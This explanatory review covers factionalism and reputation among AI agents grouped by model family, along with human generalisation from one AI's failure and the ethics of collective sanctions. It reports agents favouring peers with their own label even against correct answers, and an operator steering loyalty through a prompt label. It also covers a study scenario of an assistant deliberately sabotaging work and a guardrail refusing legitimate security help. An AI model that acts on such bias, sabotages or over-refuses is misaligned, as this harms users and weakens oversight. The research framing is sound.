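To detect factions, the researchers looked at whose votes agents followed. Suppose agent A writes to agent B in four rounds, and in three of them B's next vote matches the vote A announced. The link from A to B then has a strength of 0.75. The first measure divides the average strength of links between agents with the same label by the average for agents with different labels. Pairs with no contact count as zero, so the ratio rises both when agents write mainly to others with their own label and when those recipients vote the way the sender announced.

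For the second measure, an algorithm groups agents that often agreed into clusters without using the labels, and a score shows how closely the clusters match the labels. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is exact. An experiment counted as showing a split only if it passed two statistical tests on each measure. The table gives the range of the second measure's score across group sizes and family mixes.

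| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No names | Actual model | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True names | Name shown | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled names | Name shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled names | Actual model | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colour shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names counted as splits, and none of the 12 without names did. The pattern held when all families had equal numbers, when one was larger than the rest, and when the researchers removed Gemma from the groups.

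### Why the shuffled names matter

When agents see true names, a split could come from the names themselves or from how each model writes and votes. Shuffling the names separates these causes, because if conduct were the cause, the clusters would still follow the actual models. In the 12-agent Exclusion game with equal families, the clusters followed the names shown (a score of 0.58) much more closely than the actual models (0.03).

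Two of the 12 shuffled experiments also showed a split along actual models. Both had nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those sizes, giving every agent a false name means giving all the members of one family the same false name, so the groupings by actual model and by false name overlap.

Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether models recognise their own family by style. Each model found messages from its own family slightly more predictable than other messages, whether or not it saw names. But how readily agents adopted a peer's vote depended on the family name they were shown. When asked which family they themselves belonged to, the models answered correctly 35 percent of the time without a label, and repeated a false label 78 percent of the time when given one. One Qwen model, told that it was a GPT agent, wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our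 collective influence". An operator can apparently choose which family an agent sides with by labelling the agent in its prompt.

The colour tags teal and coral divided the Exclusion groups at least as sharply as family names did. Family names might carry associations from training data, but the colours have no associations with AI developers, which rules out that explanation for the split. These agents were therefore following a tag, and the split didn't require group reputation.

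### What the factions cost

Groups with true names took 30 percent more rounds on average than groups without names and generated 55 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process. Their success rate was 81 percent, compared with 96 percent for groups without names. The gap was wider in larger groups. In Exclusion, names lowered the success rate from 100 to 89 percent with nine agents and from 82.5 to 50 percent with twelve. The overall success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible with or without names. Groups without names won 8 games in 100, and groups with names won none.

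The voting rules help to explain this, because a candidate cannot win with only its own family's votes. In a group of twelve, with three agents from each of four families, a leader needs nine votes, the total held by three families. In a group of nine, with three agents from each of three families, a leader needs seven votes, one more than two families hold.

Factions also made groups less accurate on questions with a right answer. The researchers had groups elect a representative whose answer to a difficult science question would count for everyone. With nine agents, true names lowered the share of correct group answers from 82 to 75 percent, and with twelve from 72 to 64 percent. In one game, a Qwen agent that had the right answer voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later it switched to the wrong answer itself,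 and the group eventually elected the other agent and got the question wrong. The agent had not yet received any messages from a Qwen model when it gave this reason, though the remark sounds like a judgment based on group reputation.

The results of these games may not generalise far. The agents knew little about one another apart from the labels, so they had little else on which to base a choice. Agents in Leader Election were also told that the leader would speak to humans on the group's behalf and pass on their orders, which might make an agent want a leader like itself. That can't explain the factions in Exclusion, which were stronger even though that game has no leader. The models were all small and open-weight, and the agents gave up nothing of their own by backing their family.

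### When favouritism comes at the agent's own expense

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) varied that last condition. The study put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent saw a log of what it had given, what it had received and from whom, and which group everyone belonged to. The agents then made separate one-off decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Favouritism is the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider, so a split of 8 and 2 counts as 6.

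In the costless version of the decision, the agent must give away all ten points. In the costly version, it may keep as many as it likes. Chen ran both on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. The table shows selected results, in points. The "history effect" is the extra favouritism that appears when the agent can also see the log.

| Model | Label alone, costless | Label alone, costly | History effect, costly |
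|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect when they could not keep any points for themselves. When they could, the median effect fell from about 6 to about 2. The wording of the first task partly explains the higher median. When Chen deleted the sentence telling GPT-4.1 mini that it would receive nothing either way, the share of decisions giving everything to one candidate fell from over half to a quarter. The model made no such decisions when it could keep points.

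When there was a cost to favouritism, most of it came from the log. The history effect was positive on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and reached roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of them. It grew with the number of rounds in the log, although on GPT-5.6 Terra it reached full size after only two. On the smaller models, its size depended heavily on how the prompt was phrased, and a plain-prose version removed the effect from GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strong claim only for the nine stronger models.

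The effect extended to strangers. The log announced two newcomers, one with each label, who had not yet dealt with anyone. With GPT-4.1 mini, the history added 3.5 points of favouritism towards the newcomer with the agent's own group label, almost as much as the 3.8 it added for familiar members. Chen also gave familiar candidates new names, so that the agent couldn't match them to the log. When their labels were hidden too, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the labels were visible, the new names made no difference on 11 models and little on the rest. The group's past therefore affects how an unrecognised agent, such as the importer's, is treated only through its label.

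### What the agents learn from the log

Chen's agents seem mainly to copy their own side rather than judge recipients as a discriminator does, although the history effect looks like group reputation. When the agent's group favoured the other group in a scripted log, the agent did the same on all 15 OpenAI models, with favouritism scores between −0.8 and −9.0. When everyone in the log shared equally, scores were between 0 and 1.6. A scripted log of only the agent's own past gifts produced at least 70 percent of the full log's favouritism on 13 of the 15 models.

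This also explains the zeros in the table. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly from the first round, so the log it later read contained only even splits. When given a scripted log in which each group favoured itself, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group (−3.2) but barely copied favouritism towards its own (0.8). A population of agents on the newest models might therefore never start favouring their own groups by themselves, but two of these three models would do so if they joined a population where agents already did.

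### When an individual's record contradicts the group's

One of the scripts resembles the importer's problem. In the log, each group favours its own members, but the insider the agent is considering has given it only 0 to 2 points out of 10 every time, while the outsider has given it 8 to 10. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest still gave more to the insider.

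A rough calculation can separate the two influences if we assume that favouritism is the sum of a response to the groups' conduct and a response to the candidates' own conduct. The two responses add up when the candidates behave like their groups, and the second is subtracted from the first when they behave in the opposite way. The response to the groups' conduct is therefore half the sum of the two results. GPT-4.1's favouritism was 6.42 points in the first case and −1.62 in the second, so its response to the groups' conduct is (6.42 − 1.62)/2 = 2.40 points, or 37 percent of its favouritism in the first case.

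| Model | Favouritism when candidates behave like their groups | Favouritism when they behave in the opposite way | Weight on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 4.31 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.56 | 3.77 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −0.24 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −1.62 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | −5.70 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −8.85 | under 1% |

The percentages are approximate because they assume that the candidates' conduct was equally one-sided in both scripts. The four smallest OpenAI models gave the group between 68 and 86 percent of the weight, and the other eleven models gave it less than 40 percent. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, no number of discriminators could hold off defectors if the discriminators relied on stereotypes in more than about 55 percent of decisions. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that defectors could more easily exploit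 a population of small models.

Two features of the test may make the larger models' result look better than it is. First, the question didn't repeat the candidates' group labels. When Chen displayed them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to favouring the stingy insider, by 0.5 and 1.4 points. An agent that sees a model's name in every message header also sees the group label. Second, the individual records showed how the candidates had treated the agent itself, so the agent could rely on direct reciprocity, which means returning a favour to someone who has been generous to you. The shipping agent would need a different skill, because it would have to act on how the importer's agent had treated somebody else.

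### What one member's misconduct does to the rest

Chen also added cheating by a member of the agent's own group to the log after the ten real rounds. With 14 of 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave the cheater nothing. Favouritism towards uninvolved members of the group changed by less than 1 point on 14 models, and on eight of them the change was statistically equivalent to zero.

The agents' statements about the group changed much more than their gifts. Reported pride in the group fell on all 15 models, and on 14 of them at least 96 percent of agents gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheat. Anyone who surveyed the agents would conclude that the scandal had damaged the whole group, although its other members lost almost nothing.

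These agents were slower to generalise from one act than the observers in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model. This was also true of good behaviour. When a member won a prize and shared it with the group, the agents sometimes treated that member better but hardly changed how they treated the others. Chen concludes that one act changes an individual's reputation, while agents infer a group's norm from repeated behaviour.

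Agents can also hold an offence against group members who merely tolerated it. In another script, two members repeatedly mistreated the agent while the others went along with it. On 12 of 15 models, the agent's gifts to those other members fell sharply, and it mostly kept the points for itself. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the agent's attachment to the group more than an apology or the return of the points did. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group 15 rounds later was 9.3 after a reprimand, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nobody did anything. The 25 agents that share a model have no common channel for issuing such a reprimand.

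The scandal result suggests that one bad agent may not ruin a model's name, but it concerns agents judging their own group, whose members they had already dealt with. The shipping agent is judging outsiders. Chen found that several smaller models, along with o3, gave a cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheat from the other group, so agents may be less forgiving of outsiders.

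### Does a good record bring help?

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether agents cooperate more when they can see one another's individual records. Six model configurations, each told to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas. A score of 0 percent is what everyone earns by refusing to cooperate, and 100 percent is what everyone earns by cooperating. The agents scored 7 percent without any supporting arrangement and 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly. When partners changed every round and each player could look up its new partner's recent behaviour, they scored only 32 percent.

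They did no better when they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. The figure was 23 percent in that case, although the margins of error overlap. If models can't use this kind of information, they can't reliably follow Simple Standing or Stern Judging.

The agents did not reward cooperation. They refused 80 to 100 percent of the time when their partner had refused someone in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In their written reasoning, these agents often mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions and never gave reciprocity as a reason.

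Other work shows that the effect of records depends on the setting. *SODE* found that agents cooperated more with partners who had high public scores. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 rounds of Avalon, a game in which hidden saboteurs try to spoil the group's missions, and kept notes on one another between games. In the last 30 games, the two players with the best reputations got 46 percent more places on mission teams than the two with the worst. This is a correlation among only five players, and choosing a teammate differs from giving something up for a stranger. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers knew more than their customers about what the customers needed. Among AI sellers that preferred to raise total welfare, a reputation system reduced overcharging and inadequate service but increased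 unnecessary service.

Chen and Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to disagree about whether agents respond to individual records. Chen's agents chose between two candidates, and once they had a history, most kept fewer than three of their ten points, so they mainly had to decide who would get the rest. In Tewolde and colleagues' dilemmas, an agent met one partner and had to decide whether to help at all. Model names might therefore influence which of two agents gets a contract without making agents more willing to answer a stranger's request for free.

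### A reputation that a family has earned

No published experiment appears to reproduce the situation of the importer's agent, which needs help from a stranger that sees its model's name, knows how other agents on that model have behaved, and gives something up by helping. Del Giudice and colleagues used real family names, but their agents had no record to consult and nothing of their own to lose. Chen's agents had a record to consult and something to lose, but their labels were arbitrary and unrelated to the models they ran on.

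*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) comes nearest to answering this question. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a common pot, and the researchers told them that they were playing either against "another AI agent" or against themselves. Contributions changed in five or six of nine combinations of instructions. In the first experiment, models instructed to serve the common good mostly gave less when they thought they faced themselves, and models with selfish instructions gave more. Naming the other player can evidently change how much a model gives, though it doesn't always make the model more generous. But the models knew nothing about how other copies had behaved, and neither did the agents that cooperated after Kundu and colleagues told them that the other player made decisions as they did.

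Real names may also carry a reputation that no agent earned in the game. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that 12 models from six providers strongly preferred particular news outlets, research sources and online sellers, and that different models tended to prefer the same ones. The models had learned these preferences in training. The experiment did not cover AI developers, but if models hold similar views about them, an agent could have an opinion of a model family before it meets any of its members, and many other agents would share it.

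A model family's record would probably help other agents predict how its members will behave. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents that all ran on the same model decided how much to contribute to a common fund, without a manager or any communication. Claude agents cooperated every time, GPT-4o and Gemini agents nearly always, DeepSeek agents 64 percent of the time, Grok agents 16 percent and Qwen agents never. An agent that knew these figures could make good predictions about agents it had never met, if they were working under the same instructions.

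## Do people hold one AI's conduct against other AIs?

People choose which AI agents to use and do business with, so how they judge AIs matters too. If the shipping company's manager hears about last week's refusal, she might think worse of the agent that refused, of every agent running on its model, or of AI agents in general. Most of the relevant experiments tested whether people generalise from one AI to another, unspecified AI or to AIs as a whole, and found that they do.

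### From one faulty algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people to test whether people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, an effect they call algorithmic transference. In the first, 205 people read a news story adapted from a real case in Arkansas, where the state had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had set the new figure, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was similar in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

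Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the gap could mean that people expect algorithms to make more mistakes than humans. A later study makes this less likely. All 403 participants read that 35 to 40 percent of benefit calculations were inaccurate, and some also read that states used different contractors to train their algorithms, which therefore had very little in common. A general distrust of algorithms would have kept the rating for the second algorithm high, but with the extra information it fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person.

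Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from algorithms than from people because they see algorithms as more alike. This perceived similarity is the out-group homogeneity that Masuda built into his model. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. This difference statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the gap in expected errors. Participants who knew more about AI generalised just as much.

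Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, found the same gap between AI and human errors in four experiments set in different contexts, but attribute it instead to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. By itself, that belief explains only why people expect the same AI to fail again. To expect a different AI to fail, people must also assume that it has the same limitation, so both explanations may be right. A developer could respond to the first by showing how its model differs from the one that failed, and to the second by showing that its model improves after mistakes.

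How much transference changes what people do is less clear. In three of Longoni and colleagues' studies, participants said how likely they would be to apply for a public service if an algorithm, or a person, handled the claims. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply, by 0.5 to 1.0 points out of 7. Only 24 to 30 percent of that difference came from expecting the second algorithm to make mistakes. Much of the rest could be reluctance to let any algorithm handle a claim, and the studies had no comparison group that read about an algorithm working well.

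### When an assistant does harm on purpose

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, included such a comparison but studied misconduct instead of error. They ran two online experiments with American participants and preregistered their hypotheses. In both, participants read about an assistant at a company facing an important deadline. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and many of its coworkers got into trouble for poor performance. In the neutral version, it followed standard procedure to download software it needed for its work.

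Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and its group were to act immorally, how likely they were to act morally, and how much moral concern they deserved. One item was how likely they were to do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to.

The first experiment had 720 participants. The assistant was unnamed and was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant, and participants rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. The second experiment had 684 participants. Its assistant was called Ezal, a name that people in a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. Participants read that Ezal was either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant", and then rated both humans and AIs in general.

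The table shows the ratings for immoral conduct. The last column shows how much the harmful act changed the rating of the assistant itself.

| Group rated | After a neutral act | After a harmful act | Rise for the group | Rise for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 | 1.90 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 | 2.79 |
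| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 | 2.88 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged its group's reputation, whether the group was chatbots or people. Excluding variation due to the type of assistant, the misconduct accounted for 13 percent of the variation in ratings of the group's immorality, 6 percent for moral conduct and 2 percent for moral concern. The immorality rating rose more for chatbots than for people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment neither establishes a double standard nor rules out a small one.

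In the second experiment, Ezal's misconduct made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but had no significant effect on their view of humans in general when Ezal was human. Participants also rated AIs as deserving less moral concern after the harmful act (3.65 on average) than after the neutral one (4.28). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It applies to how much one act changes opinion, since even participants who read about the harmful AI still thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally.

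After the harmful act, participants in both experiments rated the individual human assistant as more immoral, on average, than the individual AI (5.30 against 4.53 in the first experiment and 5.58 against 5.17 in the second). The paper describes the first experiment's chatbot as more harshly judged than the human, but the averages it reports show the reverse.

Like Longoni and colleagues, Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a uniform out-group and humans as a varied in-group. Personal assistants may be a narrow enough category to seem uniform too, which would explain why people in the first experiment also held a human assistant's misconduct against other human assistants. But neither experiment measured how uniform people thought the groups were. The second experiment also named the assistant, widened the groups and asked everyone about both AIs and humans. Any of these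 changes could explain why people no longer held the human assistant's misconduct against other humans.

Manoli and colleagues also raise experience as a possible explanation. People have met thousands of humans and know that their conduct varies widely, so one more bad act barely changes their opinion of humans in general. They have far less experience of AIs. As in the beta calculation, a larger change of opinion about a less familiar category doesn't necessarily show prejudice.

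Both experiments used the same office scenario and measured people's opinions right after they read it. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18 percent of the people they recruited, many for wrongly identifying whether the assistant was a human or an AI, so the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive.

### Several automated aids side by side

Participants in these experiments had only read about the AIs. Someone who works with several automated aids can see how each one performs, and so could judge each on its own record. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this component-specific trust. They call it system-wide trust when one faulty aid also lowers trust in the others.

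*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the earlier evidence. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. The faulty subsystem did not affect their trust in the other two. Later studies mostly found that people trusted or distrusted the system as a whole. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with an automated aid of different reliability. According to the review, the unreliable aid in gauge-monitoring studies like this one also lowered trust in the reliable aids, though less than trust in the unreliable one fell.

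*Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* examined how airline passengers react when an aircraft's automatic oxygen masks fail. In most cases, their trust in the other automated devices on board fell almost as much as their trust in the masks, even though those devices worked independently and hadn't failed.

Making the aids look different may not be enough to prevent this. In an experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, but people still lost trust in the reliable ones. Lopez and colleagues therefore tried giving each aid its own name and voice. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through voice assistants. Some students had one assistant for all four rooms, while others had a different assistant for each room. Everything worked perfectly in the first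 half, but in the second half the controls for one room worked only 60 percent of the time.

Trust changed for all four rooms among students with a single assistant, but fell only for the faulty room among those with four. The number of assistants had no effect on how much students used automation, however. Both groups used it less in the faulty room and about as much as before in the others. Chen's AI agents showed a similar gap between what they said about their group and how they treated its members. People may therefore treat a group's members less differently than their opinions of the group suggest.

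In this experiment, naming the assistants kept students from holding the unreliable one's mistakes against the reliable ones. In Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, participants held the wrongdoer's conduct against other AIs even though it had a name, Ezal. One likely reason is that the students knew every assistant by name and had seen each one perform, whereas Manoli and colleagues' participants knew only the wrongdoer's name. If so, customers may hold one agent's mistakes against the rest when an operator gives all its agents the same name and voice.

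### Do people blame the AI or the company?

People can also hold an AI's conduct against the company behind it. Manoli and colleagues cite two studies in which people blamed service robots less for mistakes than they blamed the firms that deployed them. They also describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a human, an AI or a corporation making a decision that put others at risk. When the decision led to harm, participants blamed the AI less than they blamed the human or the corporation. Stuart and Kneer argue that people look for someone easier to hold responsible, such as the person who created the AI.

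People sometimes judge AIs more harshly than they judge humans. In a study of 248 people by Hong and colleagues, participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for an accident, especially a severe one. But people seem less outraged when an AI discriminates than when a human does. Some of the differences may depend on how much control people think the AI had. The comparisons also differ, since people who blame a car more than a human driver could still blame its manufacturer most.

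A company may take more of the blame than its AI and still suffer less than if an employee had been at fault. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did, because they held the algorithm less responsible. The firms in the service-robot studies deployed the robots, so those results are more relevant to operators than to developers. If people treat AI agents the same way, they would hold last week's refusal mainly against the company whose agent refused, and the agent's developer might escape much of the blame.

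An AI's failure may also lower trust in other organisations that use AI. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, 200 people read that an algorithm or a person working for one county's police had failed at preventing child abuse. They then rated their trust in a police department in another state that used an algorithm or a person for such work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person. This study also lacked a group that read about no failure, so some of the gap may reflect a dislike of algorithms in police work.

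### Would a different model or developer make a difference?

None of these experiments compared a second AI running on the same model as the first with one running on a different model, so they can't show whether the shipping company's manager would treat the importer's agent differently from an agent running on a competitor's model. Longoni and colleagues' study of contractors comes closest. It found that people generalise less when they believe the second AI is different, but the researchers told participants outright that the algorithms had little in common. A different developer's name in a message header might not have the same effect.

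Longoni and colleagues also asked 299 people to generalise from one algorithm to another, one person to another, or one brand to another. After reading about wrong benefit calculations, participants rated the chance of similar mistakes at 5.14 for the second algorithm, 4.46 for the second person and 4.21 for the second brand. The brand result provides little evidence about AI brands because participants in that group mostly assumed that people had done the calculations. It also involves two separate brands, whereas a model family's reputation depends on how people generalise between products of the same brand.

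A scandal is more likely to harm competitors when the company at fault is typical of its industry, according to a marketing study by Roehm and Tybout that Longoni and colleagues cite. For example, a scandal over the meat at Burger King might lower people's opinion of Wendy's. If people think about AI developers in the same way, an agent's misconduct would hurt other developers more when the agent runs on a well-known model than when it runs on an obscure one. A developer that trained its models carefully could then lose business because of a better-known competitor's mistakes.

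## When is a penalty on a whole model family unfair?

A careful developer that loses customers because of a competitor's mistake seems to have a fair complaint. So does the importer, whose agent can't get its customs code because another company's agent refused a request last week. But the shipping company could defend its refusal by arguing that other agents on the model may behave the same way (prediction), that refusing them will push somebody to prevent a repeat (deterrence), or that they are guilty (desert). These arguments depend on different facts, so one may justify a penalty that another can't.

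### Prediction, deterrence and desert

One agent's act helps predict what others will do only if it is evidence about them, and how much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the shipping company gains 1 point when its dealings with an outside agent go well and loses 20 when the agent fails. It should deal with agents whose failure rate is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent. As calculated earlier, one failure raises the expected rate for the model's other agents from 1 to about 2 percent if the correlation between failures is weak, and to about 50 percent if it is strong, so the company should keep dealing with them only in the weak case. If it lost 60 points per failure, the limit would be about 1.6 percent, and a single failure would justify stopping in both cases. A refusal on these grounds is a precaution, so it should end once new evidence brings the estimate back below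 the limit.

A collective penalty deters only if someone who can prevent the act knows about the threat and would lose enough to act on it. The other members of the group need not be guilty or even similar to the offender. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, argues that the Athenians saw collective penalties mainly as a deterrent, not as a response to shared guilt.

A penalty is deserved only if the people who bear it did something wrong, or failed to prevent a wrong they could have prevented. Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* contrasts this retributivist view with a consequentialist one. Retributivists object to collective punishment because innocent people suffer, while consequentialists would accept it if it reduced harm enough to benefit society.

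People can accept a penalty without thinking its target deserves it. In baseball, a pitcher sometimes deliberately hits an opposing batter with the ball because the other team's pitcher hit one of his teammates. Cushman, Durwin and Lively found that fans could approve of this without holding the batter responsible.

With AI agents, too, one reason for a penalty can apply without the others. A dangerous fault in a model may justify a temporary block even if the developer took every reasonable care. An operator that used its agent to steal data deserves a penalty even if it has since closed down and cannot do so again. A fine might make a developer watch its customers more closely, even if those customers' agents have nothing in common.

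### Who bears the cost?

Collective punishment penalizes members of a category for an act they neither did nor controlled. A ban on a model can do this on a large scale. Suppose a marketplace bars all 25 agents that run on one model after one of them steals data. If each agent was earning its company 10 points a month there, the ban removes 250 points a month, and companies that did nothing wrong lose 240 of them.

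The developer loses only if its customers leave. If five of the 25 companies switch to another model and each had been paying the developer 2 points a month, the developer loses 10 points. Bystanders would then lose 24 times as much as the developer from a ban meant to punish the developer. People who use the agents also suffer, and they may depend on a service without having chosen the model behind it. A fine on the developer would be more direct, though the developer might recover some of the money by raising prices.

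A penalty can also wrong the instances only if they have interests. Some argue that an AI agent might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and that this possibility is a reason not to penalise one instance for what another did. Sceptics reply that a model trained on human writing would talk about preferences whether or not it had any, so such talk is poor evidence of interests. Even if instances have interests, a ban may not harm them, because many last for a single session and end before the ban begins, and it is hard to see how a ban could harm an instance that nobody ever starts.

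### The case for collective sanctions

Outsiders often can't tell who committed an offence, while members of the offender's group can. Levinson (2003) defends group penalties on this basis in *Collective sanctions*. His central claim, quoted in the news article *Collective sanctions widely realized*, is that a group's members may face punishment because they are well placed to identify, monitor and control the people responsible, even if nobody considers the group itself guilty.

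Levinson finds the same logic in modern law. Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs its employees commit at work. Under joint and several liability, an injured party can collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then divide the cost among themselves. He also discusses microcredit, which provides small loans to people who often have no collateral. In some schemes, such as the Grameen Bank's, borrowers guarantee one another's loans, so they have a reason to make sure everyone repays.

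In an older example, from medieval trade, merchants from one city could be liable abroad for one another's debts. A merchant with an unpaid claim could take it to the court of the debtor's own city. If that court did not make the debtor pay, the creditor's city could hold other merchants from the debtor's city liable. Greif (2002), in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, describes how this system used enforcement within each community to support trade between communities when no impartial court had authority over them. According to another version of the paper, *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange: The European Experience*, it also spared merchants from having to build a reputation with every new partner.

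Making a group liable for its members could work even between strangers. In *Communal Responsibility and the Coexistence of Money and Credit Under Anonymous Matching*, buyers and sellers trade anonymously but can recognise each other's village. Sellers can safely offer credit to people they cannot identify because villagers are liable for one another and each village can enforce payment among its own members. An agent that sees only another agent's model name is much like these sellers, since it knows the other's group but not which individual it is dealing with.

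Groups can also police themselves without outsiders punishing the innocent. In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin used game theory to describe two ways ethnic groups can stay at peace. In one, people avoid offences because they fear that a dispute between two individuals will quickly spread to the rest of both groups. In the other, which they call in-group policing, victims ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they correctly expect that group to find and punish the offender. When an offence does happen, in-group policing contains the conflict, while retaliation against the whole group tends to escalate it.

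An AI developer can do some of what a medieval city court did. It can search its records for the cause of an incident, suspend a customer and retrain a model. The 25 companies that use its model usually have none of these powers over one another. Threatening them would give them a reason to stop using the model, but no way to discipline the one at fault. The policing argument therefore supports putting pressure on the developer much better than it supports refusing every agent that runs on its models.

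### Objections to punishing the group

George Fletcher, a law professor at Columbia University, objects that a collective sanction is not right just because it is useful. In *Collective sanctions widely realized*, he argues that even if a group shares the guilt for an offence, this does not give others a right to punish it collectively.

The threat also weakens as the group grows. Suppose each of 25 agents has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident each month, and any incident brings a penalty on all of them. The chance of a penalty is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22.2 percent. A company that makes its own agent perfectly safe reduces that chance only to 21.4 percent. With 1,000 agents, a penalty is almost certain whatever any one company does, so a company that considers only the penalty has almost no reason to be careful.

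The people who impose penalties may also have poor motives. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023) presents an economic model in which an enforcer chooses how many people to punish and how severely, and concludes that self-interest and bigotry often motivate collective sanctions. For example, a marketplace that sells its own agents would profit from banning a rival's model after a minor incident.

Pressure on a group can also make it too strict with its own members, which Levinson calls excessive control. A developer that expects a heavy penalty for any misuse might train its models to refuse legitimate requests as well. Such a refusal has already hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after an autonomous agent attacked it in July 2026. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the company's security team asked a leading American model for help,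 but the guardrails that limit its help with cyberattacks blocked the request. The team used a Chinese open-source model instead.

Collective responsibility is also less necessary when outsiders can identify offenders. European merchants moved towards individual responsibility in the late thirteenth century. Greif wrote, in a passage included in P2P Foundation's *Birth of Impersonal Exchange*, that the communal system had laid the basis for its own replacement by law. In the model in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2013), courts and communities support different kinds of transaction, but the existence of courts makes community enforcement less effective. If AI agents come to carry reliable individual identities, the main practical argument for punishing a whole model family will be much weaker.

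### Does collective punishment improve behaviour?

Schild and his colleagues tested collective punishment with a game in which each participant privately writes down a number, sees a random number on a screen and earns money by reporting that the two match. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the researchers can estimate how many did. If 10 percent should have a match by chance and 28 percent report one, about 20 percent of those without a match must have lied.

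In four experiments, the threat of punishing everyone reduced dishonesty by roughly 40 percent, which Schild says is comparable to the effect of individual punishment in other studies. In the example, the share of liars would fall from 20 to 12 percent. *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment* reports these experiments and two studies of who supports such penalties, with a total of 11,020 participants. It provides good evidence that collective punishment can work when nobody can identify the individual offenders.

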